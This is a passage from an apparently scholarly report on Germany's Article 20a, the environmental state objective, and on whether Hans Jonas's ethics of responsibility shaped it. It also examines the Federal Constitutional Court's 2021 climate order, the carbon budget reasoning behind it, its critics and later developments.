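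The article contains nothing like the special procedure for approving dangerous technologies that Jonas had proposed in Frankfurt in 1987.

### Looking for Jonas in the records

Jonas died on 5 February 1993, six days before the commission's first vote. The Bundestag report of that November does not mention him in its chapter on the environment or its chapter on animals.

The Bundestag began debating the amendment on 4 February 1994. According to the verbatim record, *Plenarprotokoll 12/209* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1994), Hans-Jochen Vogel welcomed the article for the SPD but thought one short sentence would have been enough, saying that the state protects the natural foundations of life "also in responsibility for the coming generations". He had accepted the longer version because, after almost ten years of argument, getting the environment into the Basic Law mattered more to him than "constitutional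 aesthetics". Detlef Kleinert of the FDP agreed that the wording was badly crumpled and blamed fear of judges. Vogel interjected that the fear had been of the parliamentary group's leadership. Friedrich-Adolf Jahn of the CDU/CSU stressed that the environment would have no priority over other state objectives.

Neither these speakers nor Scholz, who opened the debate, mentioned Jonas in presenting the article. The omission is most surprising in Vogel's case, because the publisher's synopsis of Jonas's collected works lists Vogel among the Social Democrats who "spelled out" Jonas's ethics. In his long speech defending the clause about future generations, Vogel quoted the constitutional lawyer Konrad Hesse, the court president Roman Herzog and a former Christian Democratic official, but no philosopher of responsibility.

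Jahn opened the final debate on 30 June. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/238* (1994), he called environmental protection an "existential, long-term interest" of human beings, a phrase from the commission's report, and assured the house that the article would not endanger German industry. He did not cite Jonas either. No citation of Jonas has turned up in the speeches that introduced the article or in the commission's reasons for it, but a passing mention elsewhere is possible because the two debates had dozens of speakers and lasted most of a day and a half.

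### Where the phrase may have come from

The wording of Article 20a is closer to that of earlier state constitutions than to Jonas's imperative. Since 1984, Bavaria's constitution has called for the protection of the natural foundations of life "also mindful of the responsibility for the coming generations". Saxony's constitution of 1992 makes environmental protection a duty "also in responsibility for coming generations", which is almost exactly the federal phrase, including the word "also". Both states had members on the commission. The similarity need not mean that anyone copied the phrase deliberately, since lawyers drafting a constitution naturally look at existing ones.

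An international model with all the elements of the German phrase was available even before Jonas's book. The first principle of the Stockholm Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1972, refers to a "solemn responsibility to protect and improve the environment for present and future generations".

The word "responsibility" also had a religious history in German politics. Since 1949, the preamble of the Basic Law has referred to the German people's responsibility "before God and man". Vogel defended those words in February 1994 as a reminder, after National Socialism, that human beings are not all-powerful. In 1985 the Protestant and Catholic churches issued a joint declaration on taking responsibility for creation. The commission argued about this language. Bremen had wanted "respect for creation" in the preamble, and the justice ministry favoured "creation" as a legal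 term because it would cover both the environment and animals. Some critics found it presumptuous to put the word in a constitution, and others objected on theological grounds.

The commission's reasons for the environmental article do not mention Stockholm or the churches' declaration, so the evidence that they influenced it is also circumstantial. The state constitutions are the most likely influence because of their wording. Jonas may still have influenced the drafting of the Bavarian text, four years after his book became famous, but showing this would require evidence from Munich.

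The content of the article gives only limited support to a connection with Jonas. It refers to responsibility *for* future generations, which fits his comparison with parents. Like Jonas, it establishes a duty that does not depend on future people claiming a right. But Jonas said that, strictly speaking, we are responsible to the Idea of Man, whereas the article refers to the generations themselves. The article also requires balancing in every case, while Jonas rejected any balancing when humanity's existence was at stake. By the grades of evidence used in this report, the phrase is a parallel idea.

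### Did Brundtland take sustainability from Jonas?

The Brundtland report of 1987, named after the Norwegian prime minister who chaired the United Nations commission that wrote it, made "sustainable development" a common political term. The report defined it as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". This definition resembles Jonas's command not to compromise the conditions for humanity's continuation, which may tempt readers to derive one from the other.

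The dates make it difficult to credit Jonas with the idea of sustainability. International conservation organisations published a strategy for "sustainable development" in March 1980, only about three months after his book appeared in German and four years before the English translation. The idea itself is older. INSM's *Nachhaltigkeit als Verfassungsprinzip*, a legal opinion for a German business lobby group, traces the principle to the early nineteenth century, and the Saxon mining official Hans Carl von Carlowitz had written about the lasting use of forests in 1713.

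Volker Hauff, another of the Social Democrats whom the synopsis credits with spelling out Jonas's ethics, sat on the Brundtland commission. He could have brought Jonas's ideas to its meetings, but showing that he did would require meeting minutes, a draft or a recollection.

Brundtland's commission started from the needs of people, especially the poor, and expected economic growth to help meet them. Jonas started from the duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, and in Frankfurt he asked rich countries to make sacrifices. His ideas may have helped Germans accept the Brundtland report, but no documents support the claim that its central concept comes from him, and the claim conflicts with the term's earlier history.

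### Lawyers, and the attempts to go further

No legal commentary found for this report uses Jonas to decide what Article 20a requires. German lawyers interpret a provision from its wording, its place in the constitution and its drafting history, which Epiney documents for Article 20a with the bills of 1987 and the commission's report. A philosopher whom the drafters did not cite has no special authority in this kind of interpretation.

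Writers who want stronger protection for future people draw more on Jonas. The political scientist Jörg Tremmel opens a chapter on democracy's preference for the present with a passage from page 55 of *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*. In it, Jonas says that no public body represents the future and that the guilty will be gone by the time the unborn can demand an account. Tremmel uses the passage to diagnose a problem with democracy, not to interpret Article 20a.

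Others make the same diagnosis without drawing on Jonas. *Stellungnahme Generationengerechtigkeitsgesetz* (2025) argues that politicians who want to be re-elected have to put living voters first, and it blames the rules rather than the politicians. It quotes the former federal president Richard von Weizsäcker on the resulting neglect of the future. *Generationengerechtigkeit in der Verfassung* (2025) defends the idea that future generations can have rights, an idea on which Jonas had not wanted to base the whole duty to them. It also considers the reforms that young members of parliament have proposed too timid.

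The best-known of these reforms was a proposed Article 20b, which the Bundestag debated in October 2007. A cross-party group of younger members wanted to require the state to observe the principle of sustainability and protect the interests of future generations in everything it did. Article 20a covers only the natural foundations of life, and the group was also worried about public debt, so it proposed a matching change to the budget rules in Article 109. In *Generationengerechtigkeit im Grundgesetz*, Christian Calliess examined whether Article 20a and the welfare-state principle already gave enough protection. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2009. Parliament did add a limit on government borrowing to the constitution that year, which addressed the concern about public debt.

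The idea came up again in June 2016. The Nachhaltigkeitsrat's *Rechtsgutachten Verfassungsrang für Nachhaltigkeit* (2016), a legal opinion for the government's advisory council on sustainability, considered arguments for and against constitutional rank, possible wordings and their likely consequences. Five days later, the Bundestag's advisory committee on sustainable development held a hearing on the question. The minutes, the Parlamentarischer Beirat für nachhaltige Entwicklung's *Protokoll der 50. Sitzung* (2016), show that Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, began by quoting a decision of the court on public debt, in which the judges had linked democracy with power for a limited time and respect for future generations' freedom to decide. The hearing did not lead to an amendment.

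## The Federal Constitutional Court's climate order of 2021

The commission that drafted Article 20a had stated that nobody could use it to sue for better environmental protection. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court gave individuals an indirect way to do so. It held that young people could challenge a weak climate law because the emission cuts that Article 20a would require later could take away much of their freedom.

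### Four complaints about one Act

The Federal Climate Protection Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. It set emission limits up to that year for sectors such as energy, transport and agriculture, and left the limits after 2030 to a government ordinance due in 2025. The Act named greenhouse-gas neutrality by 2050 as a long-term goal but did not specify how emissions should fall between 2030 and 2050.

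The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) list four complaints. Eleven individuals in Germany and two environmental associations brought one, and ten German minors brought another. Nine people from the islands and the coast brought a third. Most of them were adolescents or young adults, and several were training to take over their parents' farms. Fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal brought the last. All the complainants argued that the Act allowed too much carbon dioxide, and they relied mainly on the state's duty to protect their lives, health and property.

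The Bundestag and the federal government asked the court to reject the complaints as inadmissible. The Green parliamentary group contradicted the Bundestag in its own statement, arguing that the Basic Law was not indifferent to people drowning on sinking South Sea islands (para. 54).

### What the court rejected

The court rejected the argument the complainants had stressed most, that the state had breached its duty to protect them from climate change. It agreed that the right to life and health creates such a duty, but it leaves Parliament wide discretion in how to fulfil it. The court finds a breach only if Parliament has done nothing, has chosen plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate measures, or has fallen significantly short of the goal (para. 152). Parliament had committed itself to climate neutrality, and the court thought that adaptation measures such as dykes and cooler cities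 could supplement the emission cuts. It left open whether Germany owes any such duty to people in Bangladesh and Nepal, but found that Germany would not have breached it in any case (paras 173–181).

The court did not find a breach of Article 20a either. It held that the article obliges the state to protect the climate and eventually to reach climate neutrality, because warming stops only when emissions no longer add to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere (para. 198). Parliament had written into the Act the 2015 Paris Agreement's target of limiting warming to well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The judges treated this target as Parliament's definition of what Article 20a demands. Parliament can change the definition but must do so openly (paras 208–213).

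### The carbon budget

Whether the Act was compatible with that target depended on how much more carbon dioxide could be emitted. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that warming is roughly proportional to the total amount people have emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a remaining emissions budget. The court used figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. From 2018 the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C (para. 219).

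The German Advisory Council on the Environment had calculated Germany's share of the global carbon dioxide budget from its 1.1 per cent of the world's population. The Council put that share at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards if warming was to be limited to 1.75°C. The Act's limits for 2020 to 2030 added up to about 7 gigatonnes, but that figure included other greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88 per cent of German emissions, so the Act allowed roughly 6.2 gigatonnes of it, which would leave 0.5 gigatonnes for all the years after 2030 (paras 231–233).

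The limits for 2030 came to 543 million tonnes, of which about 480 million would be carbon dioxide. At that rate, the carbon dioxide budget left after 2030 would last about a year. The court's round figure of 7 gigatonnes was, if anything, low. Adding up the limits in the Act's table, with linear interpolation for the years without an energy figure, gives about 7.4 gigatonnes and leaves less than 0.2 gigatonnes of the budget. Neither total includes land use or Germany's share of international aviation and shipping.

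Some of the complainants had used a stricter budget. They started from the 420 gigatonnes for 1.5°C, reduced this to 336 for the beginning of 2020, and put Germany's share at 3.465 gigatonnes. They calculated that the country would use this up by 2025 at the latest (para. 72).

All these budgets are uncertain. The IPCC put the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions at 400 gigatonnes in either direction (para. 222). Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its budget of 6.7 gigatonnes. The court therefore refused to treat the budget as an exact legal limit, so it could not establish that the Act violated Article 20a (paras 236–237).

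### Why the complainants won

The judges based their decision on freedom. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, including heating, travelling, building and wearing clothes (para. 37). As the carbon budget shrinks, climate protection weighs more heavily against these activities, and the state may eventually impose restrictions that would be unacceptable today. By allowing generous emissions until 2030, the Act was already limiting what the complainants could do afterwards. The court called this an "advance interference-like effect" on their fundamental rights. Parliament had to justify this effect now because the emissions could not be reversed later (paras 183–187).

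Under the intertemporal protection of freedom, one generation may not use up much of the CO2 budget while making little effort if that would leave the next with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom (para. 192). The court used transport to illustrate the value of early planning. If people know years ahead that cars and lorries will be allowed to emit only a little CO2 from a certain date, they can choose jobs, homes and vehicles accordingly. The limit will then restrict their freedom much less when it takes effect (para. 249).

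Only the complaint from 2018 had explicitly discussed future emission cuts as a matter of freedom in general (para. 127), so the judges largely developed the winning argument themselves. The argument did not help the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, because German restrictions would never apply to them (para. 132).

The order was narrower than its reputation, because it left the 55 per cent target and the limits up to 2030 in force and gave Parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the period after 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court announced the decision in a press release of 29 April, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). Parliament amended the Act within two months, with a federal election approaching. It raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, which the court had not ordered. It also set a target of 88 per cent for 2040,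 with annual steps towards it, and brought neutrality forward to 2045.

### Jonas and the order

The court's English translation of the order does not mention Jonas, but it omits most references to German legal scholarship, and one of those may name him. In the German text, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Beschluss des Ersten Senats vom 24. März 2021* (2021), the summary of the complaints and the replies to them does not name him (paras 38–81), though the complaints themselves may quote him. A search found no commentators who link the order to Jonas, but this is weak evidence that none do, because lawyers have written so much about the order.

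Paragraph 229 is the passage closest to Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis. The court held that Article 20a imposes a special duty of care where the science is uncertain. Parliament must take account even of mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, as long as they are reliable enough. Jonas would also have wanted credible warnings to count before they were proved. But he wanted people to treat a possible catastrophe as certain, whereas the court only required Parliament to take it into account, and then resolved the uncertainty about the budget in Parliament's favour. Jonas's rule would have required the judges to assume the smaller budget if exceeding it threatened humanity's existence, but they never said that it did.

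The court also had legal sources for this duty. It cited its own 2010 judgment on genetic engineering and the 1992 United Nations climate convention, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone precautions. Jonas wrote about genetic engineering, so the 2010 judgment is a sensible place to look for an indirect influence.

The order resembles Jonas's thinking more closely on duties that correspond to no one's rights. According to the court, unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, and the complainants were not suing on their behalf (para. 109). The state's duty to protect life can nevertheless extend to future generations, even though no one holds a corresponding right (para. 146). Jonas had also separated responsibility from rights and reciprocity. But when the court explained that this duty is directed at the future, the earliest decision it cited was its own August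 1978 ruling on the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar (para. 146), issued sixteen months before *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* came out.

The judges also observed that democratic politics follows election cycles and that future generations have no voice in it (para. 206). Jonas had said in 1972 that the unborn have no lobby. By the 2000s German politicians and lawyers commonly made this point, so its appearance in the order is not evidence of his influence in particular.

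Some of the complainants came closer to Jonas than the court did. The 2018 complainants argued that the state should start from the more cautious scientific forecasts, especially when the threatened damage is so great (para. 45). The coastal complainants argued that human dignity forbids the state to destroy the conditions of existence of future generations (para. 61). This is close to Jonas's command not to compromise the conditions for humanity's continuation, although it does not use his wording. The federal government replied that such a present duty based on dignity was foreign to German constitutional law (para. 70).

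The court left open whether there is a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". Such a right might apply if people could survive in a ruined environment only through measures so extreme that social, cultural and political life lost its meaning (para. 114). Jonas made a similar distinction when he asked for "genuine" human life and not just survival. The judges did not need to settle the question because they found that the state had not failed to avert a catastrophe on that scale (para. 115).

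The court accepted the argument about freedom but not the one about survival. Jonas had started from the duty to ensure that humanity continues, and accepted that people would have to give up comforts and some economic freedom for it. The court started from the freedom of living people and asked how the state could protect the climate while restricting that freedom as little as possible over time. It also held that climate protection has no absolute priority (para. 198), whereas Jonas allowed no balancing when humanity's future was at stake.

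Jonas and the court both saw a danger in delay. Jonas had warned in his Frankfurt speech that emergencies leave no room for democratic procedure. The complainants used the same reasoning when they warned of an "emergency stop", a term the court adopted for what Parliament had to prevent. But Jonas was worried about political freedom, while the court was worried about the whole range of everyday activities that depend on fossil fuels.

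### Criticism and replies

*Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* reports that hardly anyone in Germany had foreseen the outcome. In *Bundesverfassungsgericht*, Ekardt (2021), who had represented one of the successful groups, called the order presumably the most far-reaching climate decision by any supreme court, though his subtitle also mentions weaknesses. His introduction credits the court with recognising legal claims of future generations, but paragraph 109 of the order rules out such claims. Bodle and Sina (2021), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act*, correctly explain that the right to protection belongs to people alive now.

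Several lawyers thought the court had invented the intertemporal character it attributed to fundamental rights. In a critical article, Kotulla (2022) notes that this character was previously unknown and that the court discovered it unanimously and without an oral hearing. The rights themselves were old, and the court had already allowed people to challenge a law before it harmed them if the harm would be irreversible (paras 108 and 130). The new step was to apply this to nearly every activity of nearly everyone in the country.

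Calliess (2023), in *Der Klimabeschluss des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, asks whether this amounts to a fundamental right to climate protection. Formally it does not, since the court confirmed that nobody can sue under Article 20a alone and turned away the two associations that had presented themselves as "advocates of nature" (paras 112 and 136). In practice it comes fairly close, because a law that restricts freedom must now be compatible with Article 20a, and judges decide whether it is. The Christian Democrats who voted against the article in 1993 had feared something like this.

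Müller-Franken objects in *Mit dem Klima lässt sich nicht verhandeln* that the carbon budget is uncertain however one calculates it. Yet by the logic of the decision, Müller-Franken argues, Germany may in principle emit no more carbon dioxide once it has used up its share. The court was less strict, since it would still permit emissions beyond the budget where the freedom at stake outweighs climate protection (para. 120). It also noted that technology for removing carbon dioxide might enlarge the budget (para. 227).

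The court found the number too uncertain to prove a breach of Article 20a but good enough to prove a danger to freedom. It reasoned that a significant risk is sufficient reason to demand precautions, even when nobody can show that the damage will occur (paras 194 and 247). That reasoning is defensible here because the court demanded only a plan for the years after 2030, but it would be much less convincing as a reason for closing a factory.

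The democratic objection to the order is that elected majorities should decide how much to spend on the climate and when. *Judikative als Motor des Klimaschutzes?* (2023), a study published by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), attributes the growing role of supreme courts to the failure of political majorities to adopt policies compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. A critic could accept this explanation and still say that those majorities were entitled to their decision. The Constitutional Court replied that Article 20a exists to restrain short-term politics, and that it was holding Parliament to a target Parliament had chosen.

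Parliament is not entirely free to choose a weaker one, though, because it would have to justify the step backwards under Article 20a (para. 211). *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026), a guide for members of the Bundestag by its research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, still lists this requirement among the limits on new climate laws, along with the duty of care and the duty to keep the law up to date with the science. Jonas, who had wanted constitutional law to make majorities take account of the future, would probably have agreed with the judges.

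### The law since 2021

The court has since applied its doctrine cautiously. In January 2022 it refused to hear complaints by young people who wanted stricter climate laws from several of the federal states. It reasoned that the states have no carbon budgets of their own, so their laws do not use up later freedom in the way the federal Act did. In December 2022 it turned away a complaint about the lack of a general speed limit on motorways, because the complainants had not shown that this omission in particular would later lead to drastic restrictions on them. Geiger's *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG* asks in its subtitle whether the later decisions were a step back after two steps forward.

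Article 20a has been more effective in defending climate laws than in forcing Parliament to pass them. In March 2022 the court largely upheld a Mecklenburg-Vorpommern law that makes wind-farm companies offer shares to their neighbours, accepting climate protection as one of the reasons for restricting the companies' freedom. But in November 2023 it struck down the transfer of 60 billion euros of unused pandemic credit to a federal climate fund, because the transfer violated the constitutional limit on borrowing.

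Parliament changed the constitutional limit on borrowing in March 2025 and put climate neutrality into the text of the Basic Law for the first time. The new Article 143h allows the federation to borrow up to 500 billion euros for additional investment in infrastructure and in reaching climate neutrality by 2045. Of this, 100 billion goes to the climate fund. The article does not itself oblige the state to be neutral by that date, although judges might take it into account when they interpret Article 20a. Future taxpayers will repay the debt and so bear part of the cost of measures meant to protect them.

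Parliament loosened the Climate Protection Act. Since July 2024 the government no longer has to react each time a single sector exceeds its annual emissions limit, but only if projections show, two years in a row, that Germany as a whole will exceed its total for the years up to 2030. Greenpeace and others went back to court that year, and two of their cases were still pending in March 2026. In one, their lawyers, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), told the court that the experts the court had consulted confirmed the complaint, and that the government essentially denied having any constitutional responsibility. In the other, they concentrated on missing measures, above all in transport (Rechtsanwälte Günther, 2026).

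The two associations whose complaints the court rejected in 2021 have also filed a new one, together with four individuals, who can rely on their own freedom. BAUMANN Rechtsanwälte drafted the complaint, and Ekardt is again among the counsel.
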